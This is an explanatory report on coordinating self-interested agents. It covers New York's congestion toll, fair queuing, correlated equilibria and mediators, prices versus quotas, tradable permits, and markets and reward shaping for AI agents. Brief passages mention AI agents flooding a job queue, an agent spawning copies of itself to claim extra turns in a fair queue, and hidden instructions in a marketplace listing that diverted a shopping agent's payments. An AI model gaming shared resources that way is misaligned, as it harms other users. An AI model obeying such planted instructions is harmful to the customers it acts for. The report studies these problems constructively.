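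Taxi passengers do better. In the interim figures, they were charged an average of about $1 per trip and saved nearly two minutes, so the charge paid off for anyone who valued their time at more than $31 an hour. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) consider this a major flaw, arguing that the scheme is unfair to people who drive their own cars and relatively ineffective, since private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A taxi that spends all day there probably causes far more delay than a commuter's car that parks at nine in the morning. A per-trip charge is in principle closer to a marginal-cost toll because it rises with use, but New York has set it very low.

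Before New York's toll began, the analysts Komanoff and Wagner forecast that city residents would pay 61 cents of every dollar it collected (Streetsblog USA, 2023). The toll raised $500 million for trains and buses in its first year, according to *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026). It is also helping to fund a $1.9 billion upgrade that will replace subway equipment from as far back as the 1930s, according to *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade* (Knapp, 2026). Much of the benefit from the revenue therefore goes to people who use public transport, including those who never drove into the zone.

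The toll may also have affected the housing market. In *A Price to Enter*, Xiao and Takayama (2025) estimated that home prices in the zone fell by about 3.3 per cent and rents by 3 per cent after the city announced the toll. The falls were sharpest just after the announcement and then faded, and they were larger for cheaper homes and just inside the boundary. Lower rent helps a tenant who signs a new lease and hurts the landlord, although Xiao and Takayama describe renters as more exposed.

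The housing estimates are less certain than those for traffic. Xiao and Takayama had only 22 areas inside the zone, where homes cost about twice as much on average as in the comparison areas. They matched areas on other characteristics to reduce this problem. Their comparison of homes on either side of the boundary uses sales up to December 2024, before the toll began, so it measures only what buyers expected of the toll.

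### How much a flat toll gives up

In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) studied how much a city loses by keeping its toll fixed instead of varying it with traffic. In their basic model, commuters want to cross a bridge at various times during the morning rush. They can take public transport, or they can drive, which means paying the toll and possibly queueing or arriving early or late. A varying toll can replace the queue as the thing that spreads drivers out over the morning, while a fixed toll can only reduce the number of people who drive. A second model covers a city centre where fewer cars get through when there are too many on the road.

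In simulations, the fixed toll that raised the most revenue brought in roughly 80 to 90 per cent as much as the best varying toll. Travellers' total costs were at most 8 to 25 per cent above the minimum. With settings that matched New York's, the fixed toll raised about 97 per cent of the maximum revenue, and total costs were less than 1 per cent above the minimum. The gap is wider where public transport is a poor substitute for driving, so New York's result may not hold in a city with few trains.

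This supports New York's choice of a flat price through the day. It doesn't settle whether $9 is the right price, and it leaves out the other ways the charge departs from a marginal-cost toll. In the models, all commuters are equally bothered by delay, and in the city model, the centre is a single pool of traffic, so the models can't show what New York loses by ignoring distance or by charging taxis so little. Those two choices may well reduce the benefits more than the flat price does.

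### Will the effects last?

SparkyData reports that fewer vehicles were entering the zone after twenty months than in the first year. Stockholm is the best guide to longer-term effects. Prajapati summarises earlier research which found that Stockholm's toll cut traffic by roughly 20 per cent during a trial in 2006, and that the reduction lasted after the toll became permanent. Cook and colleagues note that public support in Stockholm rose from 36 per cent before the launch to 66 per cent a year later. Support in New York was 29 per cent just before the toll began there.

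The time savings outside New York's zone may be less durable than those inside it. Faster roads tend to attract new drivers, and the toll discourages them from entering the zone but not from driving between Brooklyn and Queens. Stockholm's long-term fall in traffic does not show whether savings of a few seconds on untolled roads would last.

The toll has also faced legal challenges. The federal government tried to revoke its approval in February 2025, and Judge Lewis Liman ruled against the government in March 2026. The government appealed in June and was still pursuing the appeal in November (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). In July, the appeals court rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties. The toll remains in force, and on 18 November, according to Nessen, the federal government offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes that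 can include tolls like New York's.

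## How do schedulers, signals and mediators coordinate agents?

A toll changes the price of a road and leaves the choice to the driver. A coordinator can instead assign drivers to roads, decide whose request goes first, give advice, or act for agents that ask it to. These methods differ mainly in how much the coordinator must know and whether agents would follow it voluntarily.

### A rota for the two roads

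If drivers split evenly between Pigou's roads and the two halves swap roads each day, everyone's trip averages 3/4 of an hour. A scheduler could arrange this by number plate, sending odd plates down the narrow road one day and even plates the next.

The scheduler needs data on how much traffic slows each road and how many drivers are coming. If demand doubles, the narrow road should still carry the same number of cars, which is now a quarter of the drivers. The rota then takes four days to complete, and the average trip takes 7/8 of an hour.

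The rota needs enforcement, because drivers gain by taking the narrow road when it isn't their turn. Suppose a fifth of the drivers ignore the rota and always take the narrow road, which then carries 60 per cent of the traffic. They spend 0.6 hours on every trip, while drivers who obey average 0.8. If a share c of drivers cheat, each cheater saves an average of (1 − c)/4 hours a day compared with those who obey. Drivers therefore gain by cheating until everyone does it and every trip takes an hour again.

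A barrier that reads number plates would stop the cheating outright. Cameras could also work if drivers who break the rota lose later turns on the narrow road. An illicit trip saves half an hour and each lost turn adds half an hour, so if the cameras catch one illicit trip in ten, the penalty must exceed ten turns. With this penalty, the scheduler also acts as a toll, except that drivers lose time instead of money.

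Some schedulers can work with far less information and no policing. *On the Price of Anarchy of Cost-Sharing in Real-Time Scheduling Systems* (Georgoulaki and Kollias, 2019) studies jobs that choose time slots on a shared server. The server costs 1 for each slot it runs in, and the jobs in a slot split that cost. In a small version of the paper's worst case, six jobs could all run in hour 3 for a total cost of 1. Two of them could also run in hour 1 or 2, one in hour 2, one in hour 4, and two in hour 4 or 5.

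The jobs can get stuck with a pair in hour 1, a pair in hour 5 and single jobs in hours 2 and 4, at a total cost of 4. Each job in hour 5 has a cost share of 1/2. Its share would stay the same if it moved to hour 4 and rise to 1 if it moved to the empty hour 3. The worst-case loss from this kind of miscoordination grows with the square root of the number of jobs.

The remedy is to have each job name a payment as well as a slot, and to run the server only in slots whose payments cover the cost. A job paying for hour 5 can then move to hour 4 for free, because the job already there covers the full cost. Georgoulaki and Kollias proved that the worst equilibrium now costs twice the minimum, however many jobs there are. The operator doesn't need to know the jobs or their deadlines in advance. The guarantee holds for a server with a fixed running cost but can fail if the cost rises with the load.

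### Taking turns in a queue

A queue that serves requests in order of arrival encourages the kind of flooding that jammed the job queue in Anthropic's experiment. Nagle analysed this problem in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (RFC 970, 1985) for packet switches, which pass small blocks of data, called packets, across a network.

Suppose a link can carry 100 packets a second and four senders each send 25, so everything gets through. If one sender raises its rate to 225, then 300 packets arrive each second and only a third get through. Under first-come-first-served, that sender gets 75 packets through and the others about 8 each. The others can recover their share only by flooding the link too, which returns everyone to 25 and leaves a long queue.

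Overload can cause packets to be lost as well as delayed, because packets have a limited lifetime and a switch discards any that expire. Nagle showed that if the overload lasts, packets leave the first switch with almost no lifetime left, so the next switch discards all of them. In a test on his own network, 916 packets piled up, but the connection timed out before the queue was long enough for packets to expire, so the test confirmed the build-up but not the total loss.

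Nagle's solution gave each sender its own queue and took one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. In the example, every sender gets 25 packets through even when the fourth floods the switch, because the fourth sender's extra packets wait behind its own earlier ones. A sender now does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting at the switch.

This changes the consequences of greed without changing any sender's program or goal. Senders cannot disobey, since the switch controls the link. Nagle thought it would be difficult to order all senders to behave well, because good behaviour is hard to define from the outside. He compared badly behaved senders to telephone devices, banned in Brazil, that rapidly redial engaged numbers.

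The switch has to know who sent each packet. Nagle warned that a malicious sender could use many false addresses and get a turn for each. An AI agent that can start copies of itself might do the same, unless the queue counts the copies as one sender. Making each switch fair also does not make the whole network fair, and taking turns works best at a choke point, such as the entrance to a large network.

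Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* studies how much a queue rule can achieve when users are selfish. Each user chooses a sending rate and cares about both that rate and how many of its packets are in the queue. The switch has no information about how users weigh the two. If the total rate is R, as a share of the link's capacity, the queue holds R/(1 − R) packets on average.

Suppose ten identical users each gain 4 per unit of sending rate and lose 1 for each packet waiting. Their combined benefit is

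4R − R/(1 − R),

which is highest at R = 1/2, where it equals 1. Under first-come-first-served, each user bears only part of the delay that its extra packets cause. At equilibrium R is about 0.69, and the combined benefit falls to about 0.51.

Shenker's preferred rule, Fair Share, gives top priority to all of the lightest user's packets and to an equal amount of everyone else's traffic. Anything above that amount gets lower priority. Suppose a light user sends at a rate of 0.1 and a heavy user raises its rate from 0.6 to 0.8. The light user's average number of waiting packets triples from 0.33 to 1 under first-come-first-served, but stays at 0.125 under Fair Share.

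With ten identical users, Fair Share lowers R to the ideal 1/2. When all of them send at the same rate, any extra packet gets the lowest priority, so the user who sends it bears all the added waiting. A marginal-cost toll has the same effect on incentives, but Fair Share needs no money and adds no delay.

Shenker also proved that no rule in a broad class guarantees an efficient equilibrium when users have different preferences. Fair Share still guarantees three things that first-come-first-served does not: there is only one equilibrium, users can find it by simple trial and error, and no user would prefer another's combination of speed and delay.

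### Advice that agents want to follow

A coordinator with no control over the road or the queue can still give advice. In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz describe such a coordinator as a system administrator who can recommend actions but not enforce them, and suggest using one for congestion control and load balancing.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the idea with a game of Chicken. For example, two drivers might approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends.

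| Chicken | Other gives way | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently gives way with probability 2/3. Giving way then has an expected payoff of 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3, as does going. Both drivers go and get nothing with probability 1/9.

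Now suppose a coordinator picks one of three plans with equal probability. In one plan both drivers give way, and in each of the other two a different driver goes. The coordinator tells each driver only what that driver should do.

A driver who hears "go" knows that the other was told to give way, so going is worth 7 and giving way is worth 6. A driver who hears "give way" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Giving way is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to obey if they expect the other to obey. Each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, which is more than 14/3.

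This is a correlated equilibrium, a set of recommendations that every agent wants to follow as long as the others do. The recommendations must be private, because a driver who knew that both had heard "give way" would go, and get 7 instead of 6. Drivers would also obey a public coin toss that decides who goes first, but they would get only 4.5 each on average.

The coordinator can do a little better than in Aumann's example. If it tells both drivers to give way half the time and uses each of the other two plans a quarter of the time, the average payoff is 5.25. A driver told to give way would then do equally well by going. If the coordinator told both to give way any more often, drivers would disobey, so no signal can get both of them the full 6.

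Aumann gives a general test for whether an agent will obey. Let p(a, k) be the probability that the coordinator recommends action a to this agent and k to the other, and let u be this agent's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative b, the sum over k of

p(a, k) · [u(a, k) − u(b, k)]

must be at least zero. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the best signal quickly. The coordinator has to know the payoffs to set them up, and the agents have to know the probabilities and trust the draw.

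Advice alone cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma or improve Pigou's roads, because in both cases some agents would gain by ignoring it.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people follow good advice often but not always. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the evidence. In one experiment with Chicken, people followed about 75 per cent of recommendations that were in their interest and 53 per cent of those that were not. In another, the researchers designed the game so that obeying either instruction was worth the same, but people followed the milder instruction 75 per cent of the time and the aggressive one only 65 per cent. People also obeyed less when the advice led to more unequal payoffs. A coordinator that relies on advice should probably make obeying clearly more rewarding than disobeying, as Aumann's signal does and the 5.25 signal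 does not.

### Handing over the decision

A mediator can do more than an adviser because it chooses the action of any agent that delegates to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the idea, and Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator announces a rule in advance. If both prisoners delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects on that prisoner's behalf. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the game becomes:

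| Mediated prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, as the bottom two rows show. If the other prisoner cooperates or defects, the mediator defects, so delegating and defecting yield the same payoff. If the other prisoner delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Delegating is also better than cooperating directly in every column. When both delegate, each gets 2, and no change of plan, even a joint one, would make both better off.

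Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if one prisoner is certain to defect, the other gets 1 by either defecting or delegating and has no reason to switch. But even a small chance that the other will delegate makes delegating the better choice. The mediator has turned an incentive failure into a mild form of miscoordination, since a prisoner loses nothing by trying the better option.

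A mediator needs to know who has delegated and which actions are good for the group. It doesn't have to watch or punish anyone else. The prisoners must be sure that it will follow its rule. They must also be unable to take back control after delegating, because otherwise a prisoner could delegate and then defect.

Larger groups are harder to mediate. Suppose three people each have 1 and can contribute it to a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. Each ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end up with 1 each and the third with 2. A mediator that contributed for any two who delegated would encourage the third to stay out. To prevent this, it has to contribute only if all three delegate, so a single stubborn or faulty member can end the cooperation.

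People may also be reluctant to delegate. Forges and Ray describe a related experiment in which pairs could commit to a random device before learning what it would choose for them. In one such game, committing yields an average payoff of 4, while the only equilibrium without the device yields 3. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs accepted the device, although about 70 per cent of participants accepted a similar lottery when it was an individual choice. Participants may have doubted their partners or disliked a device that often left them with the smaller payoff.

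Tennenholtz also uses the word "mediator" for a third party that only promises payments. Two agents choose between a fast server, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value. The third party promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other agent does, the first now does better with the fast server and the second with the slow one. They choose different servers, so the third party pays nothing.

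Nobody ever has to pay this charge. It works only if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, so it can fix miscoordination but can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without actual payments. The agents also have to believe that the third party could pay.

### Mediators for traffic

A navigation service could act as a mediator on Pigou's roads by promising to split traffic evenly at random if every driver delegates, and to send everyone else down the narrow road if anyone refuses. A driver who delegates expects a trip of 3/4 of an hour, while one who refuses spends an hour on either road, so everyone prefers to delegate.

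The threat is harsh because a gentler one would not stop drivers from leaving the service. If the service kept to the even split after one driver left, that driver could take the narrow road every day and spend only half an hour on it. But carrying out the threat would also punish all the drivers who had delegated, and one broken phone could trigger it. A real service would have to tolerate some drivers who don't delegate, and they would have faster trips than its users.

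*Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators that have different amounts of information and identifies a natural class of them that can produce fair and efficient outcomes that no group of agents would want to abandon. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, describes mediators as more powerful than advisers but less powerful than dictators. Mediators can achieve better outcomes than ordinary or correlated equilibria allow, but they can't match a central authority's power because agents can always refuse to delegate to them.

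### Controlling only some of the traffic

A coordinator that controls only part of the traffic can still reduce delays for others. In Stackelberg routing, the coordinator routes its share first, and everyone else then chooses their own routes. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader moves before its rivals.

Suppose the coordinator controls a share s of the cars on Pigou's roads, up to half. Splitting them evenly would waste much of its influence, because every free driver takes the narrow road anyway. It does better to send all its cars down the wide road. The average travel time is then

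s · 1 + (1 − s)² = 1 − s + s².

Controlling a tenth of the traffic reduces the average travel time from 1 hour to 0.91 hours. Controlling a quarter reduces it to about 0.81 hours, which achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement, and controlling half reduces it to the ideal 0.75 hours.

The coordinator has to know how the free drivers will respond, but it does not need their agreement. But when it controls a quarter of the cars, those cars take an hour while everyone else takes 45 minutes. Few drivers would volunteer for that, so the method suits vehicles that are already under central control, such as a city's own fleet.

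A private fleet would use its control differently. To minimise its own total travel time, it would send half its cars down each road. If the fleet made up half the traffic, the overall average would be about 0.81 hours instead of 0.75. Even a selfish fleet reduces congestion somewhat, because it accounts for the delays its cars cause one another on the narrow road.

### Mediators for AI agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents delegate to a mediator whose full plan the agents knew in advance. Mediation was one of the two most effective of the four mechanisms they tested. They also proved that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable mediator can make that outcome an equilibrium. As with the two prisoners, the players may still not settle on it.

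Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose intervening earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. They use "mediation" broadly, to include bans, payments and signals. In one of their invented examples, two parties choose AI agents to negotiate a contract, and one party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool strengthens that party's bargaining position. When it is allowed, each party gets 3.90 in equilibrium. Banning it raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that loses the tool gets slightly less than before, 3.85.

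One calculation of what mediation could achieve used real bargaining data on 13 language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 per cent. The calculation left out one older Gemini model, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. A scheme that recommended pairs of models, and gave vouchers to users who followed the advice, raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

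These gains were calculated from average payoffs between models that are now outdated, and nobody has tested the schemes on people choosing agents. The calculation also assumes that the platform knows how every pair of models will perform together. A real platform would have to repeat those measurements whenever a new model appeared, and a mistake could do harm, as the excluded Gemini model shows.

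## When is a price better than a direct allocation?

An authority that knows every agent's costs can charge for something or ration it and get the same result. On Pigou's roads, it can set a toll on the narrow road equivalent to half an hour of travel time, or give permits for that road to half the drivers. The average trip takes 3/4 of an hour either way. The choice matters when the authority has to act before it knows the costs, and the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better in that case.

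### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), imagines a planner deciding how much of a good, such as clean air, a firm should produce. The best amount is where the benefit of an extra unit (the marginal benefit) equals its cost (the marginal cost). But the marginal cost differs from what the planner expected by an amount θ that averages zero. The firm produces the planned amount anyway if it is given a quota, but if it is given a price, it produces until its marginal cost reaches that price, so it makes less when costs are high and more when they are low.

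The advantage of the best price over the best quota, in expected benefits minus costs, is

Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The variance σ² is the average of θ². With each extra unit, C″ is how much marginal cost rises and B″, which is negative, is how much marginal benefit changes. The planner should use a price if Δ is positive and a quota if Δ is negative.

Suppose C″ is 1 and θ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the variance is 1. The planner sets the price at c, the marginal cost it expects at the target. If costs turn out high, the firm produces one unit less. This lowers its marginal cost from c + 1 to c and saves c + 0.5.

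The value of the lost unit depends on B″. If B″ is −0.5, marginal benefit rises from c to c + 0.5 as output falls, so the unit was worth c + 0.25 and the price does better than the quota by 0.25. If B″ is −3, the unit was worth c + 1.5 and the price does worse by 1. The results are the same when costs are low and the firm makes an extra unit, so Δ is +0.25 when B″ is −0.5 and −1 when B″ is −3.

In general, the firm changes its output by −θ/C″. This change gains θ²/(2C″) on the cost side and loses −B″θ²/(2C″²) on the benefit side. Subtracting the loss from the gain and averaging over θ gives the formula.

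A hard capacity limit is like the second case but more extreme. Marginal benefit drops sharply at the limit, so B″ is a very large negative number and even a small overshoot does a lot of harm. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a factory where a shortage of one kind of ball bearing idles everything further down the line. If the limit is instead the firm's own, and its marginal cost rises steeply because its plant is full, C″ is large and a price and a quota lead to almost the same output.

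A toll and a cap work equally well on Pigou's narrow road. Suppose the authority has set one or the other, and roadworks then lengthen the trip on the wide road from 1 hour to 1.2. The average trip would now be shortest, at 0.84 hours, if 60 per cent of drivers took the narrow road. A cap keeps that share at 50 per cent and a toll lets it rise to 70 per cent, but the average trip takes 0.85 hours either way. On crowded roads, delay rises more than proportionally with traffic, so the harm each extra driver does to others grows faster than the delay that deters drivers from joining. A cap is then safer, unless drivers differ widely in how much they would pay to use the road.

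The advantage of a price over quotas grows with the number of producers if their costs vary independently, because high costs at one tend to offset low costs at another. The B″ term in the formula is divided by the number of producers, if the variance of each one's costs and the slope of their combined marginal cost stay the same. In the second case above, Δ rises from −1 with one producer to 0 with three and +0.35 with ten. A price also shifts work to whoever has the lowest costs, which fixed quotas can't do. But if all the producers' costs rise and fall together, they count as one producer. Copies of one language model doing similar work would probably have costs that move almost together.

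Weitzman assumes that the planner sets a single price or quota and cannot revise it for some time. He treats the shocks as small and the marginal cost and benefit curves as straight lines near the target. Uncertainty about benefits then affects both methods equally if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. If benefits tend to be high when costs are high, a quota does relatively better, because a price would make the firm cut output when the benefits of that output are high.

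He also rejected the common argument that setting prices requires less information, since finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right quantity. He pointed out that companies that compete in markets rarely use prices to allocate resources internally. Ford and General Motors tried it and went back to conventional planning.

### Fees and slots at airports

Many airports limit congestion with slots, which are rights to take off or land at a particular time. About 175 airports worldwide used them in 2017, according to Czerny's *Pricing Versus Slots*. Slots keep scheduled traffic within an airport's declared capacity, but they don't guarantee good use of that capacity, as a commentary from the research institute Resources for the Future points out (*Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion*).

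*Airport Congestion Management* (Brueckner, 2016) compares slots with congestion fees. Unlike a driver, an airline runs many flights and suffers some of the delay that each one causes. In the paper, the right toll for an extra flight is therefore the full congestion damage it causes multiplied by the other airlines' share of flights. An airline with 60 per cent of the flights pays 40 per cent of the damage, and a rival with the other 40 per cent of flights pays 60 per cent.

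The table shows a simple version of the model in Brueckner (2008), *Slot-Based Approaches to Airport Congestion Management*. A flight is worth $3,200 to the large airline and $2,800 to the small one, before subtracting two costs. Each flight costs its airline $10 in delay for every flight at the airport, and another $10 for every flight that airline runs, because its gates get crowded.

| Method | Large airline's flights | Small airline's flights | Charge per flight |
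|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 66.7 | 53.3 | None |
| Best tolls | 60 | 40 | $400 for the large airline, $600 for the small one |
| Slots sold at one fixed price | 56.7 | 43.3 | $500 |
| 100 tradable slots | 60 | 40 | $1,000 |

A single slot price is too high for the large airline, which already takes much of its own delay into account, and too low for the small one. It still achieves 96 per cent of the possible gain in this example. In two examples by Brueckner, with less similar airlines and steeper costs, it achieved 70 to 75 per cent.

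Tradable slots also have a single price, but they reach the best outcome because the total number of slots is fixed. An airline can get another slot only if its rival gives one up, so its purchase doesn't affect delay, as it would if the authority sold any number of slots at a fixed price. Both airlines therefore ignore their own contribution to congestion, and the same price is right for both. The initial distribution of slots affects their profits but not the final number of flights.

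Brueckner (2009), in *Price vs. quantity-based approaches to airport congestion management*, favours fixing quantities because airlines are large and unequal, whereas Weitzman's argument for doing so depends on uncertainty. Brueckner assumes that the airport authority already knows the right number of flights. If it overestimated demand, trading slots would not correct the error.

The model also assumes that airlines can't influence the charges. A real airline might understate its demand to lower the toll, and small airlines would surely object to paying more per flight than large ones. Some economists doubt that large airlines consider the delays their flights cause one another at all, because small rivals would add flights to replace any that a large airline cut. If so, every airline should pay for all the delay it causes, and a single price works as well as tradable slots.

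### Permits and auctions

Tradable permits combine the two repairs. An authority fixes the total, as a coordinator would, and the permit price changes what each use is worth to an agent. John Dales proposed a market in pollution rights in 1968. On Pigou's roads, with drivers who value an hour at $20, permits for half of them would sell for $10, the same as the ideal toll. If some drivers were in more of a hurry, they would buy permits from the rest.

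Weitzman considered letting firms trade quotas better than fixing individual quotas when many firms produce the same thing. The authority still has to choose between fixing the total and fixing the price, and that choice still depends on the slopes of marginal benefit and cost. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas may be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. With tradable permits to pollute either of two lakes, for example, firms might concentrate all the pollution in one.

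The comparison changes again if the authority can revise its decision. In the basic model in Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, firms can save permits for later, so today's permit price matches the price they expect in future. A government can use this to achieve the best outcome in every period by repeatedly updating the number of permits, but it can't do so with a price that stays fixed between updates.

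An auction can distribute the permits initially by assigning them to the highest bidders. In one common format, all winners pay the highest losing bid. Brueckner finds that such an auction works as well as slot trading if airlines bid honestly, but notes that they have a reason not to. Suppose there are two slots. One airline values a first slot at 10 and a second at 6, while another wants only one slot and values it at 5. With honest bids, the first airline wins both and pays 5 for each, for a gain of 6. If it bids for only one slot, there is no losing bid, so it pays nothing and gains 10. The second slot then goes to the airline that values it less.

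An auction or market also gives more weight to people with more money. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective?*, compares selling a scarce good with rationing it. Prices do better when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal. Otherwise rationing does better, because a high bid then reflects wealth more than need.

### Contracts and the Coase argument

Agents can also arrange payments among themselves. For example, the two prisoners could sign a contract under which a prisoner who defects owes the other 2. If both defect, the payments cancel.

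| Prisoner's dilemma with contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other agent does. As with a fine, any amount above 1 would be enough, but here the money stays within the group and compensates an exploited cooperator.

The economist Ronald Coase gave the general argument. Suppose a factory earns 6 from a process that costs a fishery downstream 10. If the factory has the right to pollute, the fishery can pay it 8 to stop, which leaves both better off. If the fishery has the right to clean water, the factory would have to pay at least 10 for permission to pollute, which is more than it earns from the process. The pollution stops in both cases, and the legal right only determines who bears the cost. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) gives the conditions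 for this result as well-defined property rights and low transaction costs, meaning that finding the other parties, reaching a deal and enforcing it must be cheap.

A factory and a fishery on the same river might meet these conditions, but thousands of drivers on Pigou's roads would not, because each would prefer to let the others pay someone to take the wide road. Bargaining can also break down if the fishery doesn't know how much the factory earns and offers too little.

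The order of commitment also matters. If only one prisoner promised to pay 2 for defecting, that prisoner would cooperate, and the other would defect and get 3. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that promises each player makes alone cannot secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so they had language-model agents vote on a contract that took effect only if the players accepted it. Contracts, like mediation, worked well for these agents, but rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. Contracts also need something that agents can transfer, and money may not make up for every kind of loss.

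### Payments to agents that are still learning

Coase's result assumes that the bargainers know what they want. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* extends it to the case where an agent has to learn this by trial and error and whoever pays the agent has to learn how much to pay. If the party with the right to act runs a standard learning algorithm, the other party can find payments that make the average loss from inefficient choices shrink towards zero.

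*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a harder version, where an agent's actions also change the situations it will face later. A principal, the party that pays, first estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent choose each action. Suppose a polluting route is worth 5 to the agent and a clean detour is worth 3, so the payment must exceed 2. The principal offers 2.5 for a while, and the agent takes the detour. The agent then refuses 1.25 and 1.88 but accepts 2.19, and each new offer halves the range in which the smallest sufficient payment could lie. The principal then uses these estimates to steer the agent towards the actions that are best for the two combined.

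Helou's proof requires that the agent's average regret shrink towards zero whatever payments the principal offers, and that every situation come up often enough for the principal to learn about it. The method would fail if an agent turned down good offers to drive up the price. In a simulation with one agent, a fixed subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised total welfare. The simulation did not include the first phase, so it shows that a well-chosen subsidy can work, but not how quickly a principal could find one.

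Two other papers consider many agents at once. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) shows that a principal can guide agents to the best outcome for the group by adjusting taxes and subsidies while learning their private preferences, even with noisy measurements. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) uses simpler incentives that change each agent's marginal cost. It assumes that agents respond perfectly and that one agent's best choice doesn't depend on the others'. The second assumption fits household energy use better than a crowded road. If methods like these work in practice, they will weaken Weitzman's case for quotas, because an authority could use them to correct a bad price quickly.

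### Markets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose using auctions to divide resources among AI agents that work for different people. Each user would start with the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data access or priority in a queue. The proposal follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's share, including any unspent money. Equal budgets would also answer the objection that high bids reflect wealth, at least inside the market.

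Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A person could also claim several budgets under false identities, so the market would need proof that each account belongs to a different person. People without agents would be left out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating the agents' market from the human economy to stop a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

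In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents can use an ordinary market well. In their largest simulation, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers among 300 businesses, which had their own agents. The shopping agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and a purchase that lacked any of these had no value. A customer's welfare was the value of the purchase minus its price.

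The strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare when the agents received a list of the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare further, by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

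The agents also chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price. This undermines the argument for prices, which assumes that agents compare what things cost. Some models were easy to deceive, too. Instructions hidden in a business's description often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to that business, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

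All these models are now outdated, and the agents had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, so current agents may well shop better. In principle, the marketplace could also fix the first-offer problem easily by holding all offers until a deadline and then delivering them together. This would remove the advantage of making an offer quickly without changing any agent's goal.

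## What can reward shaping fix among learning agents?

Someone who trains a group of AI agents sets their rewards and can change them directly, while road authorities and airports have to work with the goals people already have. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually does more of what led to higher rewards. Reward shaping adds terms to that reward to steer what the agent learns. This changes the agents' own objectives, so nobody has to collect tolls or look for defectors after training.

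### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train a group is to give each agent its own learning program and let it treat the other agents as part of its surroundings. A basic program estimates what each action is worth. After each reward, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards that reward. If it moves a tenth of the way, an estimate of 4 becomes 4.2 after a reward of 6. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another.

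For a single agent in a stable environment, these estimates settle on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and makes smaller and smaller adjustments. In a group of learners, the correct values keep changing, because an action's value depends on what the other agents are doing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is sound only while their behaviour is fixed, which it isn't when they are learning too.

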